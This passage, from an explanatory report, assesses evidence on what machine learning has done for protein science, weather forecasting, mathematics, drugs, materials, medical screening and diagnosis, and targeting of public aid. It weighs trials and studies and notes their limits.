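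The model learned from the Protein Data Bank, a free archive where scientists have deposited measured structures since the 1970s. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure before they can publish a paper about it. The archive holds about 130,000 different protein structures, and measuring them again at $100,000 each would cost about $13 billion. A company probably would not spend that much on training data for a product it then gave away.

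Biologists had also built a good test. Every two years since 1994, teams have predicted protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can tune a model to the answers. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their true positions. Until 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 later reached nearly 90, which the assessors regarded as equal to experimental accuracy.

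DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and its first 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021, and a year later it had published more than 200 million. The biochemist Andrea Pauli used the predictions to study how sperm and egg cells recognise each other in zebrafish. The predicted structure for Tmem81, a little-known protein, led Pauli's team to suspect that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to recognise the egg, and experiments supported the idea.

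AlphaFold added little to what scientists knew about proteins that already had a measured structure in 2021, so Hill and Stein used these proteins as a comparison group. Basic research on other proteins rose by 15–40% relative to this group. Some of that increase may be research that shifted away from the comparison group rather than additional research.

Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research, specifically in tests of whether possible drugs bind to the newly revealed proteins. Their estimate is imprecise and leaves out tests that drug companies never publish. Still, three years of data show no sign that AlphaFold has led drug developers to pursue new targets.

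AlphaFold has not replaced laboratory measurement either. The number of new experimental structures has barely changed, and many researchers use its predictions as a starting point for interpreting their own measurements. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted structures at a rate 45–49% higher than a comparison group in the same field. Since the total barely changed, some of this gap probably reflects which scientists chose to use AlphaFold.

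### Weather forecasts

A conventional forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which combines measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. A supercomputer then uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation from each new state until the forecast extends to next week.

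A learned model replaces the second stage. It learns to predict each state of the atmosphere from an earlier one by training on estimates of past weather, such as the ERA5 archive, which Pinnington (2026) describes as a blend of observations and physics covering more than 50 years. To forecast further ahead, it uses its last prediction as the next starting point.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 23 countries fund jointly, began running a machine-learning model called AIFS alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5–15% lower for most variables up to 15 days ahead. Rain forecasts gain up to a day of lead time, so a six-day forecast can be as good as a five-day one used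 to be.

The US weather agency, NOAA, launched its own machine-learning weather model in December 2025. The model produces a 16-day forecast with about 0.3% of the computing that the agency's physics-based model needs, according to NOAA (2025). Weather services without a supercomputer could therefore run similar models, for example to produce forecasts for farmers.

Both agencies found that their learned models predict the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the older models but predict the storms' strength less accurately. AIFS also works on a coarser grid, with points about 31 km apart instead of 9 km, so it can miss local detail.

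The way the early models were trained also makes the storms in their forecasts too weak. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring a town winds of 100 km/h or, if it passes further away, 20 km/h. A forecast of 60 km/h is wrong either way, but its average squared error is 1,600, against 3,200 for a forecast of 100 km/h. A model trained to minimise this error learns to predict 60, and its maps look too smooth. Newer systems instead produce a set of forecasts, some with the storm over the town and some with it passing further away.

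This distinction helps explain a dispute about record-breaking weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) recounts that Zhang and colleagues compared single forecasts from three learned models with those from ECMWF's physics-based model, and found the learned ones worse at predicting record heat, cold and wind. Other researchers found that learned models did slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. These are much more common than records, so a model has more examples to learn from.

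*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) instead tested learned models that give probabilities. These models missed far fewer heat records than ECMWF's physics-based set of forecasts, including when the researchers checked them against weather stations. This is the more useful comparison because someone deciding whether to open cooling centres needs probabilities. It covers only heat, so the doubts about extreme wind and cold remain.

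Learned weather models still depend on the physics-based systems they outperform, because those systems help produce both their training data and the starting point for each forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes real-time trials of a model that forecasts directly from raw measurements instead of from this starting point.

### Mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November.

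A result from July is the simplest illustration of why mathematics suits machine learning. The Jacobian conjecture is that if polynomial formulas turn one list of numbers into another and pass a certain test at every point, then other polynomials can undo them. Mathematicians had tried to prove this for decades, until someone using Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample with three variables. A computer can check it just by confirming that the formulas pass the test and that two different inputs give the same output, which makes the formulas impossible to undo. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it.

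Long proofs are hard to check by hand, but mathematicians can now write them in Lean, a language in which a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits this kind of automatic checking with removing a critical bottleneck. A company can let thousands of agents make mistakes and keep only the proofs that pass. It can also train models on the results of these checks, much as an advertising model trains on clicks.

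OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 showed the value of checking. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant to prove, and judge whether it matters.

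Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI companies pursue mathematics partly to show what their models can do. Nobody pays much for a theorem, but a famous proof works as publicity, and companies can get it without building a laboratory.

### Drugs

Rentosertib has one of the best human trial results for a drug developed with machine learning. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to block and to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years.

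In a randomised trial published in 2025, 71 patients in China took a drug on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo, for 12 weeks. Among the 18 who took the highest daily dose all at once, the amount of air they could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres. It fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on the placebo.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that the drug works. The trial mainly tested safety, and its groups were tiny. Given the published margins of error, the true difference between the two groups could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres. A larger and longer trial would have to show that patients stay well for longer.

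Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has gone further. Its owner, Takeda, announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two large late-stage trials. But its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI discovery is debatable.

Even with better predictions at the design stage, most of the work of developing a drug remains. Development typically takes 10 to 15 years, including animal studies and several rounds of human trials. If AI cut the design stage from three years to one, a 12-year project would still take ten. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so predicting which ones will fail would save more than designing them faster. A model that doubled the success rate to two in ten would halve the number of drugs companies have to test for each one that works. Data for such a model are scarce because each trial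 takes years and produces only one result on whether a drug works.

AI may also speed up the trials themselves. For instance, software can search health records for eligible patients, which staff otherwise do by hand. AI would help less with drugs such as antibiotics, which companies neglect partly because these drugs earn too little.

### Materials

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME model had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which should be stable enough to make. The model learned from public databases of known crystals and their calculated energies. It proposed new arrangements of atoms, and researchers then used a slower calculation based on quantum physics to check whether each would break down into other compounds.

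That calculation is a quick test of stability, but it doesn't show that the crystal can be made or would be useful. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predictions were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too rare to be practical.

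A robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make predicted compounds, and its team reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known materials in which different atoms share the same positions at random. In their view, the laboratory's software had analyzed the X-ray patterns incorrectly, so its automated test was unreliable.

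A widely cited 2024 paper seemed to show that AI greatly increased the number of materials discovered at a large company. MIT, where the paper's author was a student, later said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). Without that paper, there is little good evidence that AI has produced more useful materials, though some discoveries may be company secrets.

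### More ideas than scientists can test

Scientists see the same bottleneck in their own work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about a quarter said theirs had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

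Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. A mathematician can check a proof on a computer, but a biologist may have to make a protein and test it in a living system. Robots can do some chemistry experiments, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation becomes much harder when experiments involve animals.

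The survey probably overstates the average benefit. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, and asked them to estimate how much time they saved. Most of the authors also work for Google, which sells AI models. A longer backlog isn't necessarily bad, since a laboratory with more ideas can choose better ones, but Codreanu says in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the study did not measure the quality of the hypotheses.

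OpenAI's records suggest that much of ChatGPT's help to scientists is with desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed the messages of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's requests. Faster reading and writing will do little for a laboratory that has to wait six months to use a microscope.

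### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

If machine learning works best where data are plentiful, it may draw scientists away from subjects with little data. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*. They used one language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI, and another to place every paper in an abstract space where papers on similar topics lie close together.

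The researchers then drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers were also more concentrated on a few topics, and later papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. The amount of available data seemed to explain which topics researchers used AI to study, while funding priorities and a topic's earlier popularity did not.

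Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations, which gives individuals good reason to join in. Some of them would probably have been more productive anyway, but the pattern remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists at similar early career stages. Adopting AI for these rewards resembles the crowding into "hot" areas described earlier.

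The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science today with science before AI. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can't yet have narrowed science as a whole by much. Most of them used older methods than today's language models, and the study can't establish that AI caused the difference. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, most scientists reported broader research agendas in their fields, but about half said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

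AlphaFold shifted experimental work toward unfamiliar proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that the proportion of new experimental structures showing unfamiliar proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold 2's release, and by late 2024 the proportion was 4.4 points higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and among proteins for which AlphaFold gave high-confidence predictions.

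Sun and colleagues explain the difference by asking where a tool most improves the chance of success:

information gain = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI

Suppose a familiar project has a 50% chance of success and is worth 1 if it succeeds, while an unfamiliar one has a 10% chance and is worth 3. The expected values are 0.5 and 0.3, so a scientist picks the familiar project. A tool that raises the chances to 80% and 12% strengthens the case for the familiar project, at 0.8 against 0.36. A tool that raises them to 60% and 30% makes the unfamiliar project the better choice, at 0.9 against 0.6. These numbers are invented, but AlphaFold seems to be the second kind of tool, because what it learned about folding from well-studied proteins also applies to obscure ones.

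## What machine learning has done for health care

A correct protein structure is useful to a biologist in itself. A correct diagnosis by a computer helps a patient only if it changes what somebody does, and if the change improves the patient's health:

patients helped = patients with the disease × share only the software catches × share whose care changes × share who benefit

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and the software detects 900 of them. If doctors would have found 800 of those anyway, the software adds 100. If doctors then change the treatment of 70, and the change helps half of them, 35 patients are better off. A company that tests its model on stored cases measures only the 900 detections.

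Tests on stored cases can also overstate how well the software performs. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI beat radiologists in laboratory tests in which both read the same mammograms. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made during real screening, the two performed about equally well.

A good model may also not help the doctors who use it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The best evidence therefore comes from trials that compare the whole process of care with and without the software.

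### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

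Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the screening results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, followed the same women for two years to count interval cancers, which appear between screenings.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
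| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. It also cut the radiologists' readings by 44%, from about 2.1 per woman to 1.2. This matters in Sweden because breast radiologists are in short supply.

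The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial narrowly met its main goal. It shows that radiologists can do far fewer readings without a large increase in interval cancers, but not that AI reduces them.

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the others were presumably slow-growing cancers that standard screening would have found next time, perhaps when they were harder to treat. Some may never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and do not always become dangerous. However, about half of these 23 were of the highest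 grade.

The same uncertainty affects the trial's figures for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity, the share of breast cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). Detecting a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as detecting a deadly one, and Sánchez points out that none of the published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless cancers.

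According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started using the method. It would save much less work in countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, because there is no second reading to drop.

### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

The potential benefit is larger for tuberculosis, because many people with the disease live where there are few radiologists. About 10.6 million people fell ill with it in 2025, a quarter of them in India, according to Hindustan Times' *Global TB Report 2026*. Drugs can cure it, but only 78% of patients received treatment in 2024. *Bridging the analog divide*, a study of X-ray screening, gives one reason: more than 60% of people with tuberculosis report no cough, so clinics that test only people who cough will miss them.

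The software gives each chest X-ray a score. People whose X-rays score above a threshold then provide a sputum sample for a genetic test that detects the bacterium. The test is accurate but expensive, so the software is useful if it rules out many healthy people cheaply.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software since 2021 and has approved six products, according to GHTC's *Closing the persistent gap in TB diagnosis*. The recommendation covers people aged 15 and over and requires a confirming test. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* adds that the recommendation is conditional and rests on evidence of low to moderate certainty.

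*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the few randomised trials, run at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi. The trial assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to usual care, to HIV testing, or to HIV testing plus a computer-read X-ray. Within 56 days, five people in the first group had started tuberculosis treatment, eight in the second and 15 in the third. The typical patient in the X-ray group started treatment after one day, compared with 11 days under usual care.

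Faster treatment limits lung damage and the spread of infection. But when the researchers retested participants on day 56, they found two people with undiagnosed tuberculosis in the X-ray group and two in the usual-care group. The X-ray package cost an extra $19.92 per person. The researchers calculated a 0% chance that it was cost-effective at a threshold of $1,200 per year of healthy life gained, compared with 84% for HIV testing alone.

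This probably understates the value of the software. The researchers had expected 17% of participants to start tuberculosis treatment, but only about 2% did, so they spread the cost of the X-rays over very few cases. They also stopped counting after 56 days, too early to include most of the infections that faster treatment prevents. Even so, the threshold they chose for flagging people did little to save money, because the software flagged 305 of the 448 people who had an X-ray, and only 12 of the 279 who then took the genetic test had tuberculosis.

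A later trial used newer software to screen households in Lesotho and South Africa instead of waiting for people to visit a clinic. In *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*, Reither (2026) found that adding a blood test to the computer-read X-ray raised costs and led to fewer cases being found. Reither concluded that the computer-read X-ray alone could be effective and affordable where tuberculosis is common. Both approaches used the software, however, so the trial can't show how many cases health workers would have found without it.

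Countries are already using AI-assisted screening for tuberculosis without waiting for better trials. Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world's deadliest infectious disease leaves behind* (2026) reports that it was operating in more than 22 countries by March 2026 with support from the Global Fund, a large international funder of tuberculosis programmes. The Global Fund (2026) suggests that these programmes use computer-read X-rays first to save on genetic tests, but gives low priority to mass screening of the general population. That is sensible, because where few people are ill, most of the money goes on X-raying healthy people.

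### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship and treat everything from malaria to high blood pressure. Penda's AI Consult uses an OpenAI language model to check clinicians' notes during each visit. It shows a green tick if it detects no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and, for a serious one, a red warning that the clinician has to read before continuing.

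Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool in 39,849 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed the records. But the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and a reviewer who sees only the notes may mistake better writing for better care. Among patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

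A more independent team then ran a randomised trial with funding from the Gates Foundation. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

Those raw percentages slightly favour the clinicians without AI, but the main analysis favours those with it. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians rather than patients, so some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI and 24 saw one without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant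 either. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one could still be worthwhile. The central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the language model costs about four cents per patient. If that estimate is right, each avoided failure would cost about $8, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system. Clinicians with AI also spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics.

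Clinicians often ignored good advice, which may be one reason the effect was small. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The clinicians followed it fully only 20% of the time and partly another 57%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

The trial could also have missed benefits that are rare or slow to appear. Njeri, a Penda clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped catch an infant's heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such a child might seem well two weeks later with or without a diagnosis, so the main measure would not count the case as a success. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in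 deaths or hospital admissions.

Penda was also an unusually hard place to show an improvement. In 2019 and 2020 it had introduced simple reminders based on hand-written rules. Within a year, while Penda was also making other improvements, the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Clinics that have neither kind of tool might gain more from AI Consult than Penda did, but they might also get much of the benefit from the reminders alone.

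### When the prediction is wrong or beside the point

Hospitals have also adopted models that did not work well. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, offered a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, meaning it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without sepsis 63% of the time. A coin toss would do so 50% of the time, and Epic had reported at least 76%.

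At the threshold the researchers examined, the model raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Most of the sepsis patients it flagged received antibiotics in time anyway. Only 7% of all sepsis patients were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time.

In 2022 Epic revised the model, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe what hospitals use now, but they show that a model can spread to hundreds of hospitals before outsiders publish a thorough test of it.

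A model can also predict accurately and still do harm, if it predicts the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that patients who cost more need more help. But Black patients had worse access to care, which was part of the reason the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score.

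Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without this bias. They then worked with the manufacturer to predict health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Like clicks for a social media company, cost was convenient to predict because it was already recorded for every patient.

### Do doctors lose skill?

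Doctors who use a tool that improves their work might become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software that highlights possible adenomas raised the share of patients with at least one detected from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the additional adenomas were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

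Researchers in Poland compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without adenoma-detection software before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the study was not randomized, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or the doctors may have been busier.

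If the decline is real, how much it matters depends on how often doctors have to work without the software. A clinic that always uses it could still benefit overall. The loss would matter more during a computer failure, or after a doctor moved to a hospital that could not afford the system. Doctors can also rely on the software too much while it is running. In other experiments that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions misled even doctors who had been trained to use AI.

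There is also a little evidence that clinicians learned from the tool. During the first Penda study, the share of visits in which a clinician's initial entries triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. Clinicians may have become better at diagnosis, or only better at writing notes that don't trigger warnings. To find out which, Penda would have to switch the tool off for some of them.

### From a working model to routine use

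A company with an accurate model usually needs approval before selling it. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200 in 2025, with about three-quarters for radiology. For most of these devices, the manufacturer showed substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, which seldom requires a trial on patients. Lin and colleagues (2025) read the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices authorised up to 2023 and found that only six reported a randomised trial. A few more devices have had trials since approval, but the great majority probably have not.

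The hospital then has to check that the model works on its own patients and choose a threshold for alerts. A lower threshold catches more disease but produces more false alarms, so the right choice depends on how common the disease is and what the next test costs. In Blantyre, a threshold that seemed reasonable in pilot studies sent two-thirds of people for the expensive test. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* describes an effort to set the threshold locally in the Tondo district of Manila. Hospitals need to repeat these checks when their patients, scanners or software change.

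Fitting the software into daily work can take longer than either of these steps. Some clinics still use film X-ray machines, which produce no digital image for the software. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017, but its clinicians used the first version of AI Consult in only about 60% of visits because they had to press a button to run it. The second version ran automatically.

Penda also had to decide when the check should happen. It first checked the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Checking after each part of the record worked better, until a bug meant that dismissing one red warning could trigger another. Early versions also raised too many alarms about incomplete medical histories, so Penda relaxed that rule. It chose a faster language model over slower ones that reasoned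 better, because clinicians could not use advice that arrived late.

Somebody also has to pay for the software. A Swedish region employs the radiologists and runs the screening programme, so it keeps the savings when they do fewer readings. In the United States, a hospital that buys diagnostic software often can't charge insurers separately for using it. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of US insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only two uses of AI with more than 10,000 claims. These were assessing blood flow in the heart's arteries and detecting eye disease caused by diabetes. The numbers have probably grown since, and hospitals also buy software out of their general budgets, but regular payment per use was still rare among the hundreds of authorised devices.

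The eye-disease software is an exception. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. No specialist had to check the images, so a clinic without an eye doctor can offer and charge for a test it could not provide before. A hospital has no equally obvious way to earn income from software that gives its radiologists a second opinion on scans it already bills for.

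Liability is the least settled step. If software sends a mammogram to one radiologist instead of two and that radiologist misses a tumour, the patient might blame the radiologist, the hospital or the software company. Where the law holds doctors responsible, software that is usually right gives them little legal protection. Overriding a recorded warning could also look bad in court. Some doctors may therefore follow warnings they disagree with, even when the advice is unsafe or inappropriate, as it was in roughly one in 25 warnings at Penda.

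## What machine learning has done for public services

Governments often have to decide whom to help first without knowing who needs it most. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, separate such decisions from the question of whether the help works. A leader who is thinking of paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who is thinking of taking an umbrella to work needs to know only whether it will rain. Choosing whether to take the umbrella is a prediction policy problem, meaning a decision that depends on a forecast. In words, their argument is:

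gain from acting = value of acting, given the outcome + (value of a change in the outcome × change that the action causes)

Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, so the second part is zero. For the rain dance, the first part is only the dancers' fee, so any benefit must come from the second.

Most public services involve both making predictions and measuring effects. A government that gives cash to poor people needs to predict who is poor, which machine learning may be able to do. It also needs to know whether the cash helps, which usually takes a randomised trial.

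### Cash aid in Togo

When Togo's government launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, it had no register of household incomes. It first used the voter roll to find and pay informal workers around the capital, then wanted to reach the poorest people in the countryside. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped choose the recipients.

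One model estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square of Togo from satellite images, and the government used the estimates to pick the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest districts. The researchers then surveyed a sample of mobile phone users about their living standards, matched the answers to their phone records and trained a second model to predict poverty from the records. According to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), such records show who called whom, when, for how long and through which tower. The programme paid registered people in those cantons whom the second model predicted to be living on less than $1.25 a day, about 29% of subscribers.

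The researchers used the survey to compare this method with others the government could have used:

| Way of choosing recipients in the 100 cantons | Share of the poorest 29% reached |
|---|---|
| At random | 30% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 32% |
| Poorest cantons | 33% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% |
| Poorest occupations | 41% |
| Machine learning on phone records | 47% |

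Togo's phone-based model missed more than half of the poorest people, but it reached eight more in every hundred than choosing by prefecture would have. It could not reach the roughly 15% of households without a phone. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, its precision fell by 10–14%, which removed most of its advantage. In a simulation of a nationwide programme, the phone model would have reached 50% of the poorest people, while a well-calibrated means test based on a full household survey would have reached 63%, but Togo had no such survey and no time to run one.

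*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial that compared 27,673 people who received five monthly payments of about $14 with 21,410 who had to wait. The payments improved food security by 0.06 SD, mental health by 0.07 SD and an overall index of welfare by 0.06 SD. These gains were small, but the payments totalled only about $70. The model had selected everyone in the trial, so the trial did not test whether the cash helped them more than it would have helped people chosen another way.

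The researchers also tried to measure the effect of the cash using phone records alone, but could not. The records distinguished richer people from poorer ones fairly well, but did badly at detecting whether someone was eating better than before. A model that can predict who is poor may therefore be useless for finding out whether the policy works.

Other programmes have since adopted the method. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* reports that a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, delivered aid to 12,800 households in three and a half months instead of the usual nine, and cut operating costs by 40%. In an emergency, that speed may matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

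### When better targeting beats a larger budget

Money spent on prediction can't go to the people in need. Suppose a district has 10,000 households, 3,000 of them poor, and the government pays $100 each to as many as it can afford. It then receives another $20,000, which would buy either a prediction model or 200 more payments. With invented numbers, the poor households reached are:

| Starting point | Before | With the model | With 200 more payments |
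|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 payments at random. The model would raise the poor share of recipients from 30% to 50%. | 300 | 500 | 360 |
| 1,000 payments in the poorest villages. The model would raise the poor share from 45% to 50%. | 450 | 500 | 540 |
| 9,800 payments at random. | 2,940 | At most 3,000 | 3,000 |

The model is far better when officials know almost nothing. It is worse when they already have a cheap and fairly good guide, and it can't win when the programme already pays nearly everyone. In general, the model is the better purchase if:

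poor share with the model ÷ poor share without it > 1 + (cost of the model ÷ budget for payments)

In Togo, the phone model's result was about 1.2 times that of choosing prefectures (47 ÷ 39). The model was therefore worth using if it cost less than about a fifth of the money available for payments. For an 18-month-old model, that limit would have been only 4–8%.

The example treats a payment to anyone above the poverty line as wasted, although a household just above the line may be hardly better off than one just below it. This makes targeting look more valuable than it is. And if $100 doesn't help a poor household, neither the model nor the extra payments help.

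*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison with real data from Bangladesh, testing ways of choosing 22,000 of 106,000 households for payments of $300. A means test based on household surveys was the most accurate. But it requires a survey of every household screened, whereas an existing model that uses phone records can assess another household for almost nothing. Phone records were therefore more cost-effective when the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen. The researchers estimate that this could be true of up to 30% of social assistance programmes.

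### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used more than 40 facts about each student in grades 6 to 9 to predict their risk of not finishing high school, and sent the scores to schools. The program resembles the case in the second row of the table.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of records and found that it ranked students accurately by risk. To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students who scored just above and just below the threshold for a high-risk label, who should otherwise be similar. The label may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data were also compatible with no effect.

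They then considered a much simpler method, which directs help using only information about students' schools and districts. It would have targeted help just as efficiently, because Wisconsin's schools are so unequal that knowing where a student goes to school already gives much of the useful information. The state could have sent more money to its poorest schools without predicting anything about individual children.

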